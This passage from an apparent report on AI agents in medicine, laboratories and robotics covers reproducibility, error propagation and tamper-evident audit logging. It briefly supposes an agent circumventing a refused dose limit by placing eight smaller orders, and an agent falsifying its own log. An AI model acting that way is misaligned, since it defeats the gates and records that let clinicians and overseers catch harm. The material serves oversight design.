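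Repeated analyses of real laboratory data hint at where the variation arises. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 30 separate plans for analysing each of two existing datasets, then scored the overlap between plans from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lists of physical models to test scored 0.64 for one dataset and 0.84 for the other.

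The team then fixed one plan per dataset and repeated the analysis 35 times. For each physical quantity, the middle half of the results spanned less than 1.8% of the median for one dataset and less than 0.06% for the other, with some outliers. A laboratory could therefore remove much of the variation by reusing one plan that a scientist has approved, but any wrong assumption in that plan would affect every repetition.

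### Consistent errors and harmless differences

Llama's blood pressure entries show that a model can act consistently and still be wrong. At the low temperature, Llama wrote the same entry in all five runs of each of the ten tasks, and every run failed. At the higher temperature, its entries varied between runs on all ten tasks, and 28% of the runs passed.

Robots can also repeat errors. In one of *CLIFT*'s tests, π0.5 lost its grip on a bottle, which tipped over, and the robot still performed the insertion with an empty hand. Repeating that movement precisely would repeat the failure.

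Determinism also guarantees the same output only when the input is exactly the same. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were less reliable when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An agent could therefore give one doctor the same answer every time but give a different answer to a colleague who words the request differently.

Variation can be useful as a warning. Software could have the agent draft an order five times and ask a clinician to look more closely if the drafts differ. If each draft had an independent 2% chance of containing an error, about 10% of orders would be flagged, and all five drafts would very rarely be wrong. But errors are often not independent. If the agent misreads a unit the same way every time, all five drafts will contain the same wrong dose.

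Some differences between runs are harmless. One run may read the potassium result before the medication list and another may read it after, yet both can place the same correct order. With Qwen at the low temperature, the steps differed between runs on 28 of the 50 tasks, but the orders placed differed on only three. A robot can likewise clear the plates before or after the newspaper.

In research, it can help when an agent approaches the same task in different ways. Repeated runs in *AutoScientists* (2026) produced similar overall strategies but used different models to carry them out. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found the key idea for one problem in only two of four runs, so a team that ran it once could easily have missed the idea.

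Whether a difference in actions is harmless depends on the task. A robot can usually put a fork and a spoon in a drawer in either order. But a chemist diluting concentrated sulphuric acid has to add the acid to the water, because adding water to the acid can make it boil and spatter. A test that compares only the list of ingredients would treat the two procedures as the same.

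## Reproducing what a research agent reports

People and other agents build on what a research agent reports, so one wrong finding can waste months of their work. A result is reproducible if others can obtain it from the data, code and methods described. Reproducibility is separate from variation between identical runs, because an agent can take a different route each time and still report a result that others can reproduce.

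### Four questions about one finding

Suppose an agent reports that oxidant B gives 20% more dye than oxidant A. A colleague who doubts this can check four things:

| Question | How she checks | What she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run again? | She runs the agent's analysis on the same measurements | The difference is 20% again |
| Do the data support the claim? | She looks at how the agent arranged the samples | All the samples with A stood at the edge of the plate, where it was cooler |
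| Does a new experiment agree? | She repeats the comparison with the samples in random positions | The difference is 3% |
| Is the finding new? | She searches the literature and asks specialists | Someone compared the two oxidants in 1998 |

In this example the code runs without errors, but the claim is still wrong. Code can also fail when the finding is true, for example because a software library it needs is no longer online.

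### Running the code again

Agents have become good at rerunning other people's analyses. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent the code and data from a published study. The agent must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. At first, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 95% after people corrected grading mistakes, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the designers, declared the benchmark solved.

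OpenAI's PaperBench is harder because the agent receives only the paper and has to write the code itself. At its launch in April 2025, the best model earned 21% of the available credit across 20 machine-learning papers. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this score is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Both tests run entirely on computers. A high score doesn't mean that the published conclusions are right or that a laboratory could obtain the same measurements.

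Rerunning code can still expose mistakes that reading a paper would not. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents each typically led one study. Reviews that involved running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers missed when they had only the text. When reviews covered only the text, agents often overstated null findings (results that show no effect) and overlooked errors in their experimental code.

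### When the conclusion doesn't follow

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects.

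Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for graphics processors. It could use the web, but the papers weren't available there. The papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with a script to reproduce every result. People only had to fix a bug in the agent software, set up accounts, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

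The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their main criticism was that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the project on tables, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found none of them useful, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

Dishonesty doesn't explain these failures. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents dropped attractive claims that tests contradicted. When a replication seemed to reverse one agent's result, the agent checked the statistics and found the mistake.

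The agents were poor at judging which experiments would answer the question. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged it more harshly than other reviewers would. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

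Agents in drug research make similar mistakes. *TxBench-PP* (2026) covers preclinical pharmacology, the study of drugs before they reach human volunteers. Its team reviewed 1,834 failed runs by hand. Of the scientific errors they could identify, 71% concerned the method or the choice of cutoffs. In one task, an experiment measured two kinds of chemical tag on proteins. The answer was in the data for one tag, but the agent analysed the other, so anyone who reran its code would get the same wrong answer.

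A correct answer can also lack support. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) uses artificial patient data in which the testers know the true causes of disease. Agents must first build a measure of the disease from the records, and they earned no credit for this step in 416 of 540 runs. In three of the runs, agents identified exactly the right causes, but the reasoning behind their answers differed widely. Some agents ran an analysis but neither cited it nor changed their conclusions.

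Scoring only the final answer treats a lucky guess the same as a sound result. Testers can detect some guesses by removing the decisive data and running the agent again. If the agent gives the same answer with the same confidence, it probably didn't base that answer on the data.

### How one early error spreads

A wrong answer does more damage when an agent uses it in the next step. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), an article in BioPharma Dive, opens with a chemistry agent being asked whether a molecule has known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. The question matches an example in *ChemToolAgent* (2024), which is probably the article's source.

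In that example, the agent receives the molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing chemical structures as text. The text describes two glaucoma drugs, timolol and brinzolamide. The agent sends it to a tool that predicts side effects, and the tool rejects it as invalid. The agent then tries to convert the text into a standard form. It eventually answers yes, but the correct answer is no.

In a longer project, that "yes" could lead the agent to drop a usable drug and spend its remaining budget on a worse one, even if it made no mistakes in any later step.

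The tool's rejection warned the agent of its mistake, but other mistakes produce no warning. In SMILES, CCO is ethanol, the alcohol in wine, while COC is dimethyl ether, a flammable gas. The two molecules contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Both strings are valid, so if the agent swaps two letters, the next tool will calculate the properties of the wrong substance without an error message. In the analysis tasks of *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, agents' most frequent error was to give the right formula but the wrong arrangement of atoms.

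Agents often give tools the wrong inputs. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared a drug-discovery agent with three other configurations. The other three each chose the right tools but gave them wrong inputs in 573 to 611 sessions, while DrugCoding did so in 132. Altered molecule strings accounted for much of the difference. It is unclear which part of DrugCoding prevented the errors, because the systems differed in several ways.

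The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether a molecule stays the same as it passes between tools. Software can do this by calculating a standard identifier, such as an InChIKey, before and after each conversion and stopping if the two differ.

An agent can also go wrong because a tool returns too little information. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. In the most common failures, the database or the connecting software passed on only part of the relevant information. Such a response looks successful, so an agent may report "no known side effects" when side effects are known but the database didn't return them.

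*Mozi* (2026), which proposes an agent system for drug discovery, describes how such errors build up. If $\epsilon_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$, and the errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps are sound is

$$P = (1-\epsilon_1)(1-\epsilon_2)\cdots(1-\epsilon_n)$$

With a 2% chance of error at each of 20 steps, the chance that a project contains no errors is $P = 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so about a third of projects contain at least one. If a check after each step finds and corrects 80% of the errors, the chance of error per step falls to 0.4%, and $P$ rises to about 0.92. *Mozi* proposes such checks between the stages of drug discovery, because choosing the wrong protein at the start invalidates everything that follows.

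The formula does not include when an error happens or how much depends on it, even though a mistake in the first step can spoil all twenty results and one in the last step spoils only one.

Correcting the first error is often enough to repair a failed run. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) introduced disturbances into tasks that required agents to use tools, then traced each failure to its source. Correcting the source would have rescued 71 of 98 failed runs, made up of all 48 runs with only one main error and 23 of the other 50.

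An agent may not be the best checker of its own mistakes. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may generate text that supports its earlier false claim, even though it labels the same claim false when given the claim alone. A designer could therefore give each important intermediate result to a separate checker, without the agent's earlier reasoning.

Errors spread through physical experiments too. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, based on a TechCrunch report, describes a project that combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's chemistry system, Maria. The AI proposed a reaction, chemists adjusted the plan, and a robotic laboratory ran 384 experiments. The central step failed, and chemists then discovered that nearly all the experiments contained two incompatible ingredients. Neither the people nor the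 AI had noticed this beforehand.

One experiment had worked without the problematic ingredient. Without that initial success, the team might have concluded from 384 experiments that the reaction was impossible, but those experiments shared a flaw and so gave far less evidence than their number suggests. The team replaced the ingredient and changed other conditions, and then 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven reactions worked in a single container.

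### The A-Lab dispute

The chemists looked for a mistake because the reaction had failed. People are less likely to look for one after an apparent success, such as that of A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. A-Lab combined robots with several algorithms and was not mainly a language-model agent. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested the starting powders and temperatures, and another algorithm revised the recipes that failed. Robots mixed and heated the powders. Other models then identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged.

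Identifying the products was the weak point. The predicted compounds were ordered, meaning each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in many real materials two metals share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. An ordered compound and its disordered version can have very similar X-ray patterns, so a laboratory can make a known disordered material and mistake it for a new ordered one.

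Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's products in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. The team also found that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

The A-Lab team replied that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but that they had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. They continued to defend the work as a demonstration of automated synthesis. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, because a laboratory can make powders without supervision and still misidentify them.

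Leeman and colleagues used the published data to check whether A-Lab's claim was supported and whether the materials were new, so they didn't need to repeat the syntheses. Running A-Lab's software again would have given the original answers, and remaking the powders would have helped little if the same software had identified them. To settle the question for a particular compound, chemists need a measurement that can distinguish order from disorder, such as neutron diffraction in suitable cases.

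### Novelty and credit

A finding can be true and well supported but already known. In a blind comparison from the experiment with 936 agents, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers.

Searching the literature can reveal earlier publications, but not unpublished work that someone has given to the agent. This is at the centre of a dispute over an enzyme. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

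Rerunning the analysis or repeating the experiment could confirm that the enzyme system works as Anthropic described, but it can't settle who deserves credit for the discovery. To judge that, outsiders need to know what the researchers gave the model, what the model added, and which of its suggestions the researchers had already considered. A model might contribute an important step to a discovery that other people had mostly made.

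Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem because their agents had no access to the original authors' papers or findings, so an agent that reached the same conclusion could not have copied it. Most real projects can't keep agents from seeing the scientists' findings, since scientists use agents to work on their own unpublished data. These projects could instead attach to each claim a list of the unpublished inputs and who supplied them.

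### What each remedy can certify

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent's findings easier to trust. Each one covers only part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged code and data | The analysis gives the same result again | Whether the analysis was right |
| A link from each claim to its evidence | Readers can find the evidence for this exact wording | Whether the evidence is strong enough |
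| Promotion only after stronger tests | The finding has survived those tests | Any error that the tests share |
| A machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the statement matches the claim in words |

A replication package should contain the raw data, the code, the exact software versions and the settings. For laboratory experiments, it also needs the instrument's calibration and the batch numbers of the reagents. It should also include failed and abandoned runs, because without them readers can't tell whether the agent tried one analysis or picked the best of fifty.

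Editing a claim can break its link to the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that changes after a person has approved it. For example, the agent writes "B gave more dye than A on this plate", and a scientist checks the data and approves the sentence. A later edit shortens it to the general claim "B gives more dye than A". The evidence and approval are genuine, but they apply to the earlier version.

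Tiltack and colleagues propose a permit that allows one exact version of a text to be published once. Before issuing it, software checks six things, including the evidence, the analysis runs, the human approval and whether the page shown to readers matches the approved text. If any check fails or is inconclusive, the software issues no permit. The team tested the rules in formal models with more than 110,000 possible states, but has not yet tested the system in the field.

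The permit is unreliable if the judgement behind it is poor. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checker already in use accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. A checker that compared answers directly with the evidence accepted only 41 of them, but it also accepted fewer of the supported answers.

DeepScientist, a system that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2025, screens ideas in stages. A language model first scores many ideas. The system then tests the most promising ones, and only those that beat the existing method go on to further analysis and a written paper. The system produced about 5,000 ideas and tested around 1,100, of which 21 led to progress. Weng and colleagues report that its methods beat the best human-designed ones on three AI tasks, by 183.7%, 7.9% and 1.9%.

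The later tests matter because some bad ideas will pass the first one by luck. If 1,100 worthless ideas each had a 1% chance of appearing to beat the old method, about 11 would pass. A second, independent test with the same 1% chance would leave about 0.1 worthless ideas on average. But if the second test uses the same data, an idea that fits the quirks of those data may pass both. A promotion rule should therefore require fresh data and, for important laboratory findings, also a different instrument or another team.

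This approach can also discard good ideas. The agent in the project on tables rejected its early hypotheses after small tests, and with a strict first stage, an agent would make the same mistake faster. Designers could retest a random sample of the rejected ideas to estimate how many good ones they lose.

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. If the program accepts a proof with no gaps or extra assumptions, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

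In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Readers therefore have to check which results in each manuscript are formally proved, because a formal proof of one theorem doesn't show that other papers, or the informal remarks in the same paper, are correct.

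A formal proof can be valid without proving the intended result. For example, "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such numbers exist. Similarly, if a model writes a definition that nothing satisfies, it can easily prove theorems that look impressive but describe nothing. Mathematicians therefore still have to check that the formal definitions match the intended ones, though this is usually far less work than checking a long proof. They also have to judge whether the theorem is new or interesting.

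In other sciences, a proof assistant can verify a formula or part of a program, but not that a sample was pure or that a thermometer was accurate.

### Withdrawing a finding that proves false

Suppose an agent identifies a powder as a new compound, and six months later a chemist shows that it is a known one. Deleting the claim from the agent's notes would not be enough. The laboratory would also have to deal with:

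- later results that used the compound's supposed structure
- general lessons the agent drew from its "success", such as a preferred heating time
- prediction models trained on the false entry
- vials with the wrong name on the label
- papers, database entries and patent applications
- experiments that nobody ran because the question seemed settled

Links from each result to its inputs can help with the first two items, much as they would in a patient's record. A trained model is harder to correct because engineers can't simply delete the influence of one example. They may have to retrain it without the false entry, or show that the entry made no practical difference.

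The last item is the hardest to trace, since an experiment that never happened leaves no result. If the team in the 384-experiment project had recorded "this reaction doesn't work", later agents might have avoided that reaction for years. An agent should record why it rejected an option and which finding it relied on. If someone withdraws that finding, software can then restore the options the agent rejected because of it.

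Publishers already link papers to corrections and retractions through services such as Crossmark. But an agent that read a paper before it was retracted may still have a summary of it in memory, so it would need to recheck the status of its sources before each important use.

Agents sometimes correct themselves. In the experiment with 936 agents, they commonly retracted mistaken claims in public before publication, and one posted a correction to its own headline result. But agents that had already used the claims may have missed the corrections, and the published account doesn't show whether they revised their work.

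No published test appears to measure how completely a research agent withdraws a false finding. Testers could plant an error and correct it later, as with the patient histories. This would take fairly little effort with artificial data such as those in *DrugTargetWorld*. Because testers would know which conclusions depended on the error, they could also count how many sound conclusions the agent discarded.

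## Records that let others reconstruct what an agent did

To trace a wrong dose or withdraw a false finding, people need a record of what the agent did. Hospitals, laboratories and robot makers already store large logs, but these may not show which part of a system failed.

### Logging, auditability and accountability

Logging means recording events as they happen. A log might contain the line "08:12, medication order sent", which is true but leaves out the dose, the test result that prompted the order and the person who approved it.

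Auditability requires more. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.

To reach a verdict, an auditor has to answer five questions:

- What did the agent do?
- In what context did it act, including any retries and approvals?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Who or what was responsible?
- Can the auditor trust the record?

A single missing field in a log can make it impossible to tell whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor's approval for every potassium order, but its log has no field for approvals. The log won't show whether the agent got approval, no matter how many orders it records.

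An empty log field is ambiguous too. A blank approval field may mean that nobody approved the order, or that someone did and the software failed to record it. The software can reduce this doubt by writing one entry when the approval step begins and another when it ends.

### What to record

A useful audit record for Maria Lopez's potassium order would have eight parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
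| Input | The doctor's request, the dosing rule and a potassium level of 3.2 mmol/L |
| Source | The laboratory's result number and the time of the blood test, 06:10 |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the version of its instructions |
| Proposed action | 30 milliequivalents by mouth |
| Gate decision | Allowed under version 14 of the hospital's dose limits |
| Approval | The doctor's signature at 08:10 and a copy of what her screen displayed |
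| Execution | The request sent at 08:12, with its idempotency key |
| Result | The server's reply and the order as the server stored it |

The record should also include proposals that the gate refused. If the gate limits each order to 40 milliequivalents, an agent whose order for 300 is refused could place eight smaller orders instead. A log of only successful actions would show eight acceptable orders but not the refusal.

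*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose changes, and a single component accepts or rejects each one. That component writes every decision to a permanent ledger, along with the rule behind any refusal. Sterling applies the design to healthcare billing and proves that it records every decision, but cautions that real software has bugs. The design would also enforce a badly written rule.

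Shah and Kathrotia tested how much fuller records help find the cause of a failure. They planted faults in 120 simulated agent runs, such as an approval the agent reused after a rollback or a summary that left out one of the user's instructions. With full records, their software found the exact step that caused the failure in 98.3% of the runs, compared with 16.7% when it had only a log of tool calls.

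Leaving out the links between each piece of text and its source lowered the success rate the most, to 48.3%. Leaving out the records of approvals and restored states lowered it to 65.0%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the same team chose the faults and designed the records that would reveal them. Real failures may have causes that nobody thought to record. The records need little storage, though, averaging about 524 bytes each, or roughly half a megabyte per thousand.

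Incomplete logs can also make harmless behaviour look suspicious. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Finding the cause of a tenfold overdose

Suppose a nurse finds an order for 300 milliequivalents of potassium for Maria Lopez, ten times the correct dose. It would take fifteen tablets of a common strength, so the nurse calls the pharmacy before giving her any. The record could reveal several different causes:

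| What went wrong | Model's proposal | Gate decision | Doctor's screen | Dose sent | Dose stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate had no dose limit | 300 | Allowed, no limit on file | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The gate malfunctioned | 300 | Allowed despite a limit of 40 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The doctor overrode a warning | 300 | Passed to the doctor with a warning | 300 and the warning | 300 | 300 |
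| Software changed the signed order | 30 | Allowed | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| The receiving system changed the order | 30 | Allowed | 30 | 30 | 300 |

An investigator can read each row from left to right to find where 300 first appears. If it first appears in the model's proposal, the model made the first mistake, but the investigator also has to find out why the gate and the doctor didn't stop it.

Zhang and colleagues propose labels for failed laboratory runs that separate model errors, blocked actions and device faults. The main label goes to the first event that prevented the run from finishing normally, and later faults get secondary labels. If a hospital counted only the main labels, it would blame the model for every order in the first three rows, even though adding a dose limit might be the quickest way to prevent the next overdose.

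If the model proposed a dose of 30 and the software sent 300, an investigator needs the copy of the doctor's screen to tell whether the software changed the dose or the doctor typed an extra zero.

Shah and Kathrotia point out that finding the technical fault doesn't settle who is legally responsible. The record may show that the gate had no dose limit, but whether the hospital or the vendor should have set one depends on their contract and the law.

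### Detecting changes to the record

After an overdose, someone might be tempted to alter the record. A hash chain makes such changes visible:

1. Software puts the first entry through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code.
2. The software copies this code into the second entry, then calculates a code for the second entry as a whole. That code goes into the third entry, and so on.
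3. An auditor repeats the calculation from the start. If someone has changed the dose in the second entry from 300 to 30, its new code doesn't match the one stored in the third.

If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the code for that entry is

$$h_i = H(e_i,\, h_{i-1})$$

Someone who controls the whole log can still cheat by changing an entry and recalculating all the later codes, or by deleting the most recent entries. To prevent this, the hospital can regularly send the newest code to an outside organisation. Digital signatures also help if the people who manage the log don't have the signing key.

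Nian and colleagues rank records by the strength of this protection, from records with none, to logs that only accept new entries, to hash chains, to signed records, which outsiders can verify for themselves. Zhang and colleagues built a laboratory log that only accepts new entries, and they acknowledge that it needs more protection against people with administrator access.

A hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. If a laboratory's software records 5 ml but the pump delivers 50 ml, the chain preserves the wrong number. An agent that can write to its own record can also falsify it, so separate software should write the entries to a store that the agent can't change.

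### How practical such records are

Nian and colleagues support their case with three kinds of evidence. They first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that software with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

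That argument is indirect, because the scan looked for security problems rather than missing records. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence group, so some of the others may be false alarms. The scan also didn't cover commercial products.

A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It stores each decision in a signed hash chain. In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

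A delay of 8.3 milliseconds makes no difference to a medication order or most laboratory steps. But Figure's Helix model sends a movement command every five milliseconds, so a robot can't wait for a check like this before each command. It could apply the check to whole steps, such as "pick up the pan", and record the individual movements without delaying them.

The third test concerned missing logs. The team gave each agent in a group a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, so that an auditor could later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harder test, with all agent names removed, it identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time.

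This method works only if someone has set it up beforehand. It also identifies who wrote a text, which doesn't help establish what a pump or robot arm did.

All three tests used the team's own tools, and nobody has yet used those tools together to audit a real system from start to finish. The delay measurement is the most convincing, since speed is easy to measure. It shows that keeping good records adds little delay, but not that the records lead investigators to the right answer.

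### Record formats in the three settings

Clinics have the most developed formats for these records. HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, defines two types. *Resource Provenance* describes who or what created a particular version of an order or note, on whose behalf, and from which sources. *Resource AuditEvent* describes an event, such as someone reading a chart or a server accepting an order, and whether it succeeded.

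The application that makes a change writes the Provenance record, so an agent's software would be describing its own work. But the system that receives the request often writes an AuditEvent, which gives investigators a more independent account.

HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event record it, even though this creates duplicates. Missing or conflicting entries can then reveal a problem. If the agent's software logs an order for 30 milliequivalents and the pharmacy's system logs one for 300, the fault lies somewhere between them.

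In the draft of FHIR's sixth release, a Provenance record can show that software acted on behalf of a doctor. But the "on behalf of" field can't identify another piece of software, so the record can't show that one agent gave the task to another.

HL7 is also drafting *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which covers how to label data that an AI has wholly or partly inferred. One of its formats, *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, records which model the software used, along with the input and output. A hospital would still need to record the gate's decision, for example as a separate AuditEvent.

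Laboratories can use PROV, a general format for recording provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and whoever was responsible. For example, a dye measurement is a thing, the instrument run that produced it is an activity, and the scientist who ordered the run is responsible.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed log based on PROV. It records six types of event: proposal, gate decision, command dispatch, device acknowledgement, completion and compensation. Each event lists the earlier events that led to it, so a scientist can trace a strange result back to the measurement that prompted the experiment. The software sends no new command until it has saved the proposal and the gate decision.

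The team's basic log stores commands, device events and the raw data that devices exchange. It doesn't yet link causes to effects or export to PROV.

FHIR's provenance records are also based on PROV, and software can convert them to PROV, according to HL7's *auditevent mappings*. A hospital could therefore connect an automated laboratory's record of a blood test with the order that relied on the result. The conversion can't add anything that either system failed to record.

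Robot developers usually record continuous streams instead of separate events. ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, can save timestamped camera images, joint positions, forces and commands. The log needs both the commands and the measured movements, because a gripper can receive a command to hold a glass and still drop it.

Video takes up most of the space in a robot's records. A camera that produces four megabits per second fills about 1.8 gigabytes an hour, so a robot with three cameras needs more than five gigabytes an hour. The robot could keep only the last few minutes of video and save them permanently after a collision or an emergency stop, but it would then lose footage of slow harm that triggers no alarm at the time.

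### Why clocks matter

When several devices act together, an investigator has to know what happened first. Suppose a robot's arm bumps into someone. The force sensor records the contact at 14:03:10.20, and the motor controller records the start of braking at 14:03:10.15. The robot seems to have started braking 50 milliseconds before the contact, as if it had detected the person before touching them.

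But if the sensor's clock is 120 milliseconds fast, the contact really happened at 14:03:10.08 and the robot started braking 70 milliseconds later. Its cameras may have missed the person entirely.

Small errors build up during long experiments. A clock that drifts by 20 millionths of a second every second is off by about 1.7 seconds after a day. If the software corrects this by setting the clock back during a run, a later event can appear to come before an earlier one.

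Zhang and colleagues want to record two times for each event: the device's own time and the time on a central counter that only moves forward. The log would also store the known difference between the clocks and how fast it is changing. The order in which messages reach the central computer isn't reliable evidence of the order of events, since a message from one device may take longer to arrive than a message from another.

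An investigator can use links between causes and effects to work out the order of some events without clocks. If a heater's acknowledgement refers to a particular command, the command must have come first. But a robot arm's movement and a spill across the room may have no such link, so the investigator still needs accurate times.

In hospitals, the delay between an event and its entry in the record is often much longer than any clock error. A nurse may give a tablet at 8:00 and record it at 8:30. FHIR's AuditEvent has separate fields for these two times, and an investigator should use the time the tablet was given to work out what the patient had already taken.

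### Legal duties to keep records

The law already requires some of these records:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b) (US) | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information | In force; most organisations had to comply by April 2005 |
| 21 CFR Part 11, section 11.10(e) (US) | Organisations that keep electronic records under FDA rules | Keep a secure, time-stamped trail of entries, changes and deletions, without hiding earlier values | In force since August 1997 |
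| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, Annex III (EU) | Makers of machines sold in the EU | For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, enable records of safety-related decisions and their retention for one year | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (EU) | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

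HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, doesn't list what a log must contain. A hospital might comply by logging only who opened which chart and when, which wouldn't be enough to explain how an agent caused a tenfold overdose.

Part 11 applies to records that the FDA requires, for example in drug manufacturing, so most university laboratories fall outside it. It requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, which means an agent can't sign in its own name. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would generally not enforce Part 11's audit-trail requirement, although other FDA rules can still require much of the same information.

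The Machinery Regulation also requires makers to enable a five-year log of changes to a machine's safety software. Its rule on recording safety decisions is harder to interpret, because it covers machines whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". A robot maker could argue that this excludes a robot whose model stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which can include medical software.

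The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for clinical work, where an error can go unnoticed for years. A hospital should keep an agent's records at least as long as the orders and notes they explain.

### When someone has a right to erasure

A permanent record can conflict with privacy law. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The organisation can refuse in some cases, for example if another law requires it to keep the data. A hospital can therefore often refuse to delete a treatment record, but the maker of a home robot may find it harder to justify keeping video of a family's kitchen. In the US, HIPAA lets patients request corrections but gives them no general right to erasure.

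Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. A designer can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate encrypted store and putting only their hashes in the chain. To erase someone's data, the organisation deletes the details and the key that decrypts them. The chain stays intact, but the auditor can no longer read the deleted details.

Ordinary hashes aren't enough to protect short pieces of information. A seven-digit record number has only ten million possible values, so a normal computer can hash them all within seconds and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. The hashes may still count as personal data while the organisation holds that key.

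Erasing a record can also remove the source of something the agent still has in memory. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original conversation as long as the agent keeps any memory based on it. If a patient has the conversation erased, the software should delete the memory too, because otherwise the agent may act on a statement that nobody can check.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to reconcile detailed records with privacy law. Recording less would solve part of the problem. A robot could blur faces before it saves a video, and a clinical agent's log could point to a test result in the patient's record instead of copying it.

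### When the stated reason isn't the cause

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This record can mislead an investigator, because the reasons a model gives for choosing a dose can differ from what actually influenced the choice.

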